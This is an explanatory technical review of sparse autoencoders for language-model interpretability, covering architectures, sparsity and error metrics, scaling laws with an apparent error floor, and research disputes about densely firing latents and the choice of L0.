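# Why sparse autoencoders leave persistent reconstruction error and learn densely firing latents

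## How sparse autoencoders work and what they leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters. But part of the model's internal state stays unexplained however large the autoencoder is, and some of its units fire on a large share of all text, although training penalises frequent firing.

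### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, holds a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the activation. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, every layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Leaving out normalisation, the stream after layer ℓ is

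residual(ℓ) = residual(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP part (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector on its own. Most of the SAEs in this literature work on the residual stream.

The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in which a model whose activations have n dimensions encodes many more than n concepts, each as a fixed direction, with only a few active on any given input. More than n directions cannot all be perpendicular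 in n dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another a little. Sparsity keeps the interference small because two overlapping directions are rarely active on the same input.

Here, a feature is a variable that the language model itself represents. If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a constant vector plus a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. An SAE is meant to recover those directions from activations alone. The Gated SAE paper adds that a sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the model stores some information in another way.

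### The autoencoder and its variants

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Here x is the activation. The matrix E and the vector a turn it into one number for each latent, which is a unit of the SAE's hidden layer. The function σ sets most of those numbers to zero and outputs f, a list of nonnegative strengths. Each column of D is the direction for one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus the constant b. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is much larger than the dimension of x. Shu and colleagues cite SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000 and 128,000 latents, which is 8 and 32 times the dimension of x. A latent may or may not match a feature, and much of the dispute over SAEs is about how closely the two correspond.

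Training adjusts all these parameters over billions of tokens to lower a loss of the form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes activity among the latents, with weight λ. The variants differ in σ and S.

The original design uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths. The penalty makes the SAE underestimate those strengths, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if a single latent's correct strength is 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, where f is the SAE's estimate. This loss is smallest at f = ½, half the correct strength. Gated SAEs reduce shrinkage by splitting the encoder into two parts. One part selects which latents are active and is subject to the penalty, while the other estimates their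 strengths. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstructions.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder values for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe this method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They also add an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, the ones that have stopped firing. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of the latents in their experiments were dead.

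A fixed k gives a token that carries little information as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which instead keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number of latents can vary from token to token. In the paper's experiments, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

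JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, so the threshold itself causes no shrinkage. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so they substitute an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold.

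### Measures of sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it fires, and a latent is dense if its density exceeds 10%. The densities of all latents add up to L0, so an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100 has an average density of about 0.08%. A dense latent in that SAE fires at more than a hundred times the average rate.

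The reconstruction error is the vector x − x̂. To put its size on a common scale, researchers divide its mean squared length by the variance of the activations. The result, called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the mean activation.

In a toy example, activations have two dimensions and a TopK SAE with k = 1 has three latents, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all constants are zero.

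| Token | Activation | Active latent and strength | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1) | A, 6 | (6, 0) | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | A, 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | B, 3 | (0, 3) | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | C, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | (−1, 3) | B, 3 | (0, 3) | 1 | 10 |

The mean activation is (2, 2). The mean squared error is 3/5 = 0.6 and the variance is 46/5 = 9.2, so FVU is 0.6/9.2, or about 0.065. Latent A fires on two of the five tokens, so its density is 40%. B's density is 40% and C's is 20%, so the three densities add up to 1, which is L0.

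*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that FVU for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, ranges from 0.06 at the first layer to 0.53 at layer 22. These figures come from the prompts of particular tasks and could differ on general text.

A low FVU is not enough to make an SAE good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a direction for each one, but would reveal no structure. Comparisons between SAEs therefore need to account for both width and L0.

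FVU also treats all variance alike, whether or not the language model makes any use of it. The cross-entropy test addresses this. Researchers run the model, replace the activation at one layer by its reconstruction, let the later layers continue from there, and see how far next-token prediction deteriorates. The usual score compares the damage with the damage from replacing the activation by zeros:

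loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12, the score is 98%. Gao and colleagues object to this score because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well. They prefer to estimate how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted.

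FVU and the cross-entropy test can also rank SAEs differently. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but it degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest level, k = 16.

### Three parts of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a weaker assumption than the superposition hypothesis, namely that only some of what a model represents is a sparse sum of directions. They write the activation as

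x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

The y's are the directions of the true features, and the w's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero on any one token. Dense(x), the dense component, is the part of the activation that is present on most tokens and is not a sum of a few rarely active features. It might be random noise, features that the model represents along curves, or something else. It can cause problems only if it varies from token to token, because the decoder's constant b can absorb a fixed offset without using any latents.

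Now suppose the SAE has learned the m most common features, each of them imperfectly, with ŷ in place of the true direction and ŵ in place of the true strength. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves

x − x̂ = Σ(i > m) wᵢyᵢ + Σ(i ≤ m) (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Dense(x)

The first sum consists of missing features, sparse features that the SAE has not learned. A wider SAE should learn more of them. The second sum is introduced error, which comes from giving learned features the wrong direction or strength. Examples are shrinkage and a latent that does not fire when its feature is present. (Engels and colleagues print this term with the opposite sign, which does not fit their definition of the error as activation minus reconstruction.) The last term is the dense component.

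Engels and colleagues assume that the SAE learns none of Dense(x), which is a simplification. If some latents capture part of Dense(x), only the rest belongs in the error.

Nobody observes the true features, so the split can only be tested indirectly. The first token of the toy example has the error (0, 1). Latent B points in that direction, but the limit of one active latent kept it inactive. If B matches a real feature, this is introduced error, because B's strength was 0 when it should have been 1. But the second token has the error (0, −1), and the two errors would fit equally well with a dense component that shifts activations up and down by one unit.

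### The two findings

The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained has 16 million latents and reconstructs residual-stream activations of GPT-4. Measured against zero ablation, it recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on the reconstructed activations predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Making the SAE wider may not close this gap, because Gao and colleagues' curves of error against width fit better with a constant term, which represents error that remains at any width.

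SAEs also learn some latents that fire densely. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and counted how often each latent fired over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Even in the least sparse SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or fewer than 80, fired on more than 10% of tokens. These few latents can still contribute more to the reconstruction than their number suggests. In an SAE with an L0 below 100, seventy such latents would supply at least 7 of the active latents on an average token.

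Dense latents are surprising because, under a penalty on the number of active latents, one latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 300 latents that each fire on 0.1%. A dense latent should survive training only if it reduces reconstruction error enough to outweigh its penalty. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more dense latents than Gated SAEs and also reconstructed activations better at the same L0, which fits this explanation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that penalizing dense latents would worsen JumpReLU's reconstructions, bringing them closer to the Gated level. They also found dense latents harder to interpret than others, though less so in sparser SAEs. With a lower threshold of 1% of tokens, the architectures no longer differed consistently, and Gated SAEs sometimes had more latents above the threshold than JumpReLU SAEs.

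A dense latent contributes to the reconstruction x̂, so the SAE captures whatever that latent responds to. The error, x − x̂, is what the SAE fails to capture. The number of dense latents therefore doesn't directly measure how much is missing, and an SAE could have either problem without the other. The two problems might still share a cause. A dense component in the activations could produce dense latents where the SAE represents it and error where it does not. A flaw in training could also cause both by misplacing latents and making reconstructions worse.

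Reconstruction error and dense latents both raise the question of how much comes from training and how much from the activations themselves. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), dense latents are either a by-product of optimisation or a response to signals that are themselves dense in the residual stream. Each part of the reconstruction error could likewise come from either source. Missing features depend on width and length of training, and introduced error depends on the encoder and the loss, so better SAEs ought to reduce both. A dense component would remain in the activations however the SAE was trained.

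## How reconstruction error changes as the dictionary grows

Researchers often call an SAE's decoder directions its dictionary. A bigger dictionary should never raise the lowest error an SAE can reach, because a wide SAE could copy a narrower one and leave its extra latents unused. Only experiments can show how fast the error falls and whether it is heading for zero. In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula for the error in terms of width and L0, and most later work builds on it.

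### A power law in width and L0

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on the residual streams of GPT-2 small, GPT-4, and a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's design. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 dimensions, they used layer 8, three quarters of the way through the network. In the other models, they used a layer five sixths of the way through. To fit the law relating error to width, they trained each SAE until its error had nearly stopped improving, because wide SAEs need more training and could otherwise look worse than they are.

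In its simplest form, the law is

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ log k + βₙ log n + γ log k log n)

L is the FVU, n is the width and k is the L0. Logarithms are natural. The fit supplies the four constants: α sets the overall level, βₖ and βₙ give the effects of k and n, and γ lets the effect of width depend on k. For any fixed k, the formula reduces to

L = A(k) × n^(−s(k)), with A(k) = exp(α) × k^βₖ and s(k) = −(βₙ + γ log k)

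This is a power law. Every doubling of the width multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−s), so the error never stops falling.

We would expect a curve like this if activations were sums of rarely active features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through the simplest case. Every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough to reconstruct it, and the i-th most common feature appears on a share of tokens proportional to i^−(1+a). The best SAE with n latents then learns the n most common features. Its error is the combined frequency of all the others, which is roughly proportional to n^(−a). With a = 0.5, an SAE with four times as many latents has about half the error. All the error in this model comes from missing features, so it approaches zero as n grows.

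The assumption that frequencies follow a power law is only roughly right for trained SAEs. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of three TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B by how often they fire. In the middle of the ranking, frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, but the rarest latents fired less often than this power law predicts. The frequencies of rare features may really fall faster than a power law, or the SAEs' 50 million training tokens may have been too few for rare latents to converge.

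### The constant term

Gao and colleagues found that their curves fit substantially better with a second term:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ log k + βₙ log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

Because the new term does not contain n, it is the error floor, the level at which the formula predicts error will stop falling as width grows at fixed L0. The constant ζ sets the floor's height, and η sets how it changes with k. For the GPT-4 SAEs, the fitted values are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

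With these values, the floor is exp(−1.32) × k^(−0.085), or about 0.267 × k^(−0.085). That gives 0.199 at an L0 of 32 and 0.177 at an L0 of 128. The table also lists the total error from the full formula at two widths.

| L0 | Width exponent s | Floor | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

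Using four times as many latents per token lowers the floor by only about 11%. Halving it would take an L0 about 3,500 times as large, far outside the range where the law applies. With a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, the floor accounts for about two thirds of the predicted error at an L0 of 32 and about three quarters at 128.

This constant surprised Gao and colleagues, who expected the error to fall towards zero because an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly. Even a perfect language model has an irreducible loss, because text is partly unpredictable. That uncertainty doesn't apply to an SAE, which receives the very vector it has to reproduce.

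They say they do not fully understand the constant, but they hypothesize that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly with width for the less structured ones. Pure noise would be the extreme case, so they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. Error fell as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. At these rates, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many latents for the noise and about 14 times as many for the real activations.

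The experiment shows that noise could bend the curve, but not that activations contain noise. It also doesn't produce a floor in the strict sense, because the error on Gaussian data kept falling. If activations were part structure and part noise, the total error might look like

L = A × n^(−0.26) + C × n^(−0.04)

The second term would shrink by only 24% over a thousandfold range of widths. A constant could therefore approximate it quite well within that range, even though the term would approach zero as the width kept growing.

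### Later fits

Engels and colleagues also fitted the power law plus a constant to SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They used the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 closest to 60. The fitted curve again levelled off above zero, and above their estimate of the nonlinear error, which was roughly constant across widths. The floor therefore also appears in a model other than GPT-4 and an SAE architecture other than TopK. Its estimated height assumes that the trend continues beyond the widest SAE in the collection, which has about a million latents.

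Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) did the largest refit in *The Geometric Wall*, measuring 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to estimate a floor, so they fitted the plain power law there. They could fit a floor at six layers, three in each model, which have SAEs of up to seven widths. Within each model, the floors were higher at layers where the activations vary in more dimensions and curve more, but they treat this as only suggestive because it comes from so few layers.

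Zaher and colleagues compared the law with a floor against three other formulas at these six layers, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that favors a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The law with a floor scored best at five of the six. One of the other formulas was a sum of two power laws, like the mixture of structure and noise above. It includes the law with a floor as a special case, with the second exponent set to zero, so it can never fit worse. It can score worse only because the extra exponent improves the fit too little to offset the penalty. The result therefore shows that a constant is adequate for these widths, but it does not rule out a second term that declines very slowly.

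The estimated exponent depends heavily on whether the formula includes a floor. At the three Gemma 2 2B layers with enough SAE widths, the exponent at an L0 of 50 was 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor and 0.12 to 0.23 without one. At the layer with the largest gap, the fit with a floor implies that the part of the error above the floor halves each time the SAE becomes about 5.7 times as wide. The fit without a floor implies that the whole error halves only when the SAE becomes more than 300 times as wide. Both curves fit the same measurements, and their predictions differ mainly for SAEs that nobody has trained.

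Zaher and colleagues also report that their exponents peak about five sixths of the way through each model, where they are within about 0.03 of GPT-4's exponent of 0.181 at the same depth. These exponents aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma fits leave out the floor and the GPT-4 fit includes one. When both include a floor, the exponents for Gemma 2 2B are about twice as large as GPT-4's. The heights of the floors aren't comparable either, because Zaher and colleagues divide each token's error by the squared length of its activation and leave out the 5% of tokens at each extreme. The law has the same general shape in Gemma as in GPT-4, but the constants fitted to GPT-4 don't carry over.

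*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the error of TopK SAEs trained on text embeddings followed a power law with no floor. Each embedding was a single vector summarising the abstract of a scientific paper. The exponents were between 0.12 and 0.18, and the fits explained more than 93% of the variance. But this result is not evidence against a floor, because the widths ran only from about 3,000 to 14,000 latents, and a floor would be nearly invisible over so narrow a range. For instance, at an L0 of 32, the GPT-4 formula has a floor of 0.199 and gives errors of 0.604 and 0.516 at the two ends of that range. A pure power law through those two points differs from the formula's value in the middle by less than 0.2%.

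Newer collections of SAEs don't necessarily make the floor easier to estimate. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, it reports results for widths of 16,000 and 65,000 at L0 targets of 80 and 160. Two widths at a given L0 provide only two measurements, too few to determine three unknowns: the level of the power law, its exponent and the floor. On the outputs of attention layers, the wider SAEs recovered the language model's performance less reliably than the narrower ones, and at one early layer they explained relatively little variance. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces. Whatever the reason, a wider SAE that reconstructs worse than a narrower one has not reached its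 best possible solution.

### Limits of the extrapolation

The error is "irreducible" only in the sense that more width does not remove it when L0, architecture and amount of training are fixed. The amount of training is a particular concern for the Gemma fits, because the widest SAEs may be undertrained. Gemma Scope's SAEs with about 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million latents trained on 16 billion. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an SAE with n latents grows roughly as n^0.65. If the same holds for Gemma, and 4 billion tokens is the right amount for the narrow SAEs, the widest ones needed about 60 billion, nearly four times what they got. Undertraining would raise the error of the wide SAEs, which would flatten the curve at its right-hand end and could make a floor appear or look higher than it is. This problem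 affects the fits by both Engels and colleagues and Zaher and colleagues, since both use Gemma Scope.

Before fitting the floors, Zaher and colleagues removed points that no version of the law allows, such as a wider SAE with a higher error than a narrower one at the same L0. This removed 19 of the 212 points, mostly from the two largest widths. The filter probably removes some of the worst effects of short training, but it also leaves less data where a floor would be easiest to see.

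Undertraining is less of a concern for the original GPT-4 fit, because its SAEs trained until they had nearly converged. The exception is the largest, with 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues ran out of computing budget before it converged and could not include it in a consistent series, so the last column of the table above is an extrapolation. They also warn that individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates. Even a fully converged SAE shows only the best that this training method can do, and a different method might do better at the same width.

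Other experimental conditions could also change the error floor. The passages were only 64 tokens long, and Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, so a fit on longer passages might well give a higher floor. For larger language models, SAEs must also be wider to reach the same error at a fixed k, and the error falls more slowly as width increases.

The formula also fails at large L0. It gives a floor of about 0.12 even at k = 10,000, but an SAE can reconstruct the activations exactly once k equals their number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the trends already bent noticeably at k = 512, where the SAEs had many dense latents and gained much less from extra width. Gao and colleagues suggest that when k is this large, an SAE can do well by learning the k directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token.

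Researchers cannot observe the floor directly. By the GPT-4 formula, an SAE with an L0 of 32 would need more than ten trillion latents to get within 0.01 of it, roughly a million times as many as the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained. Zaher and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the floor persists at infinite width, but they argue that, at small L0, curvature in the activations would leave some error even with infinitely many latents. This could be true of the SAEs that training finds, but not of the best possible SAE, which could have a latent for every direction and so reconstruct even curved data exactly.

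## The view that faulty training causes both problems

One explanation for both the persistent error and the dense latents is that training produces an SAE far from the best possible one. If so, activations could still be sums of sparse features, as the superposition hypothesis holds, and better training would recover those features. Past improvements give this view some support, since shrinkage added error to every ReLU SAE until researchers changed the encoder and the penalty, without changing the language models. Similar faults may remain in the sparsity penalty, the choice of L0, the initialization, and the text used to generate activations.

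### Why the L0 penalty permits dense latents

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of research notes that blame dense latents on the standard penalty for JumpReLU SAEs. On each token, this L0 penalty is λ times the number of latents that fire. Let zᵢ(x) be 1 if latent i fires on token x and 0 if it doesn't. Over a batch of B tokens, the average penalty is

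(λ/B) Σₓ Σᵢ zᵢ(x) = λ Σᵢ pᵢ = λ n p̄

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, n is the width, and p̄ is the mean of all the pᵢ. The first step adds up the same zeros and ones latent by latent instead of token by token. The penalty therefore depends on the mean firing frequency but not on how the firings are distributed.

For example, suppose two SAEs have 1,000 latents each. In SAE A, every latent fires on 2% of tokens, so L0 is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. In SAE B, 20 latents fire on 51% of tokens and the other 980 fire on 1%, so L0 is 10.2 + 9.8 = 20. Both incur a penalty of 20λ, although A has no dense latents and B has 20. A TopK SAE also allows both cases, because k fixes the sum of the firing frequencies but not how they are distributed across latents.

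This argument explains why the penalty fails to prevent dense latents, but not why they form. A dense latent still has to reduce the reconstruction error enough to outweigh the penalty on all its firings. It might do so by representing a dense component of the activations, or by correcting an error that the other latents leave on most tokens. In the second case, better training might make the dense latent unnecessary.

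### The quadratic-frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues add a second term to the penalty, which can be written as

λ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of each latent's frequency, so it falls mainly on latents that fire often. The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the two terms are equal. Well below p₀, the penalty is almost the same as before, and well above it, doubling a latent's frequency roughly quadruples the cost. With p₀ = 10%, the two SAEs in the example no longer cost the same:

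| SAE | L0 term | Quadratic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 latents at 2% | 20λ | 4λ | 24λ |
| B: 20 latents at 51%, 980 at 1% | 20λ | 53λ | 73λ |

During training, the penalty's effect depends on how fast it rises with a latent's firing frequency, and that rate is λ(1 + 2pᵢ/p₀). The rate is 1.02λ for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, almost the same as under the old penalty, and 11.2λ for one that fires on 51%.

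A simpler penalty would sum only the squared frequencies. That sum equals n times the squared mean plus n times the variance, so at a fixed mean the penalty is lowest when every latent fires equally often. Rare latents could fire more often with almost no increase in the penalty. Smith and colleagues note that this produces a distribution with neither very frequent nor very rare latents, which would poorly match features whose frequencies differ by orders of magnitude. Keeping the linear term preserves the low-frequency part of the distribution.

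### The experiment on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model. They compared SAEs trained with the new penalty, at two values of p₀, with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. The penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents and had little visible effect on the rest of the frequency distribution. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared well with Gated and TopK.

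Interpretability was measured with a language model. The model received examples of text on which a latent fired strongly, moderately or not at all, and wrote an explanation of the latent. It then used the explanation to estimate how strongly the latent would fire on new passages. The latent's score was the rank correlation between these estimates and its actual activations.

An SAE's overall score depends on how one averages its latents' scores. The usual method counts every latent equally, so a few dense latents barely affect the result. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100, and 80 of the latents are dense, each firing on 30% of tokens. The dense latents are 0.06% of the total but account for 24 of the 100 firings on an average token. If they score 0.1 and the others score 0.7, the plain average is 0.6996, and removing the dense latents would raise it by 0.0004. Weighted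 by frequency, the average is 0.556, and removing them would raise it by 0.144. The weighted average is closer to what a researcher finds when looking up the latents active on an ordinary sentence.

Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which most of an SAE's latents each responded to one particular pair of adjacent words, while a small group of dense latents did all the reconstruction. The plain average would be excellent, but the SAE would explain almost nothing about the activations.

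In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the plain average showed no clear pattern. By the weighted average, SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than those with the standard JumpReLU penalty, though Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but those with the new penalty became more interpretable once L0 passed a certain point, and the researchers could not explain why.

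These results show that an SAE can work without most dense latents, though its reconstruction becomes slightly worse. They give less support to the idea that a single training fault causes both problems. If dense latents were merely a by-product of the L0 penalty, removing them should not make reconstruction worse.

### The dispute over what the penalty removes

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested their method on practical tasks such as steering a model's behaviour, and that some dense latents might represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted. They also worried that the penalty might just split a dense latent into several that fire less often but are equally hard to interpret.

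Such a division greatly reduces the penalty. With p₀ = 10%, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens incurs a penalty of 2λ. Ten latents with the same decoder direction, each firing on a different 4% of tokens, incur a total penalty of 0.56λ and can give exactly the same reconstruction. The encoder only needs some way to divide up the tokens. This would be enough to eliminate densely firing latents without changing anything of substance.

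The interpretability results offer limited evidence against this. If all ten latents were as hard to interpret as the original, the weighted average wouldn't change, because their combined weight and their scores would be the same as before. The average tended to rise, which suggests that at least some firings moved to latents with better explanations. But a latent that covers an arbitrary tenth of a signal might be easier to describe than the whole signal without being any closer to a feature of the model.

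Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on the notes by Smith and colleagues. Dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, or for a common feature with several dimensions. Suppose a model represents a position on a plane for every token. An SAE could describe the position with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, and each would fire on about half of all tokens. Any rotated pair of axes would work equally well, so the individual latents would look arbitrary even though the plane had a clear meaning. Breaking them into rarer latents would move the SAE further from the model's own features, even if its interpretability score improved. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports a similar pattern, in which SAEs trained from different random seeds had different dense latents that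 spanned much the same subspace.

Bushnaq also called the penalty ad hoc. The standard sparsity penalty relates to the length of the shortest description of an activation, but it isn't clear why the spread of firing frequencies should matter. The authors agreed that something pathological might well be happening and said they had offered the method as a proof of concept. They argued that ad hoc training procedures have often worked in machine learning, provided that the evaluation captures what one cares about. Bushnaq answered that automated interpretability scores don't reliably capture this.

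A penalty on dense firing can show that dense latents are avoidable. The dispute is about whether avoiding them is an improvement, and deciding that requires independent evidence about what they represent.

### Gemma Scope 2

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers used a frequency penalty on a much larger scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main penalty is quadratic in the gap between the number of active latents and a target L0. Like the ordinary L0 penalty, it controls how many latents fire but not which ones, so the researchers add a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents.

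With an aggressive version of this secondary penalty, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In one model, Gemma 3 1B, the more frequent latents that remained were slightly less interpretable than the rarer ones. They don't say alongside this result how much the aggressive version worsens reconstruction or what happened to the signals that the eliminated latents carried. They still list the features that SAEs miss and the search for truly nonlinear features among their open problems.

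Changing the penalty can also reduce error slightly. The usual penalty in Gated SAEs does not act on the parameters that set only the latents' strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added a penalty on those strengths when training Gated SAEs on GPT-2. This reduced FVU from 0.157 to 0.146, although L0 also rose from 56.8 to 59.9. The change had a much larger effect on the latents themselves, raising the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across random seeds from 11% to 98%. In the two Gemma models tested, however, the most important latents were not unusually unstable under any of the objectives.

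### A wrongly chosen L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the model, and that an SAE with any other value learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

For example, suppose that features F and G have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they are present. G is present on half of the tokens where F is, and the limit on active latents allows only F's latent to fire. If that latent has the correct direction, the squared error is 0 when F is alone and 1 when G is also present, an average of 0.5. Adding half of G's direction to the latent makes the error 0.25 in both cases, so the SAE halves its average error by learning an incorrect direction.

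Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this effect in synthetic activations with five features, of which two are active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. When they started another SAE from this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the correlated feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, these latents acquired negative components instead.

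In a larger example, 11 of 50 features were active on average. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training tends not to settle on it, wherever it starts. An SAE that started with an L0 of 2 did not fully recover when L0 was corrected late in training, but one that started at 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features.

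To look for the correct L0 in real models, they averaged the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions over all pairs of latents, which should be higher when latents mix the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect concepts also did best with SAEs near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding an exact optimum, because in some cases it barely changes over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent.

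This may explain the error floor, which is defined at a fixed L0. If 200 features are active on an average token and an SAE can use only 32 latents, much of the activation must remain unexplained unless the dictionary has latents for common combinations of features. Even in the synthetic activations, which have no dense component, the correct dictionary leaves a large error when L0 is too low.

But if the low L0 were the main cause, the floor should fall steeply as L0 approaches the correct value. In the fit to GPT-4, it falls only from 0.199 at an L0 of 32 to 0.170 at 200. The correct L0 for GPT-4 could be much higher than for the small models that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Raising L0 is also unlikely to help with dense latents, since Gao and colleagues found many of them at large k. The synthetic features also fire unusually often. In the larger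 example, 41 of the 50 fire on more than 10% of tokens, so a perfect SAE for those activations would consist mostly of dense latents.

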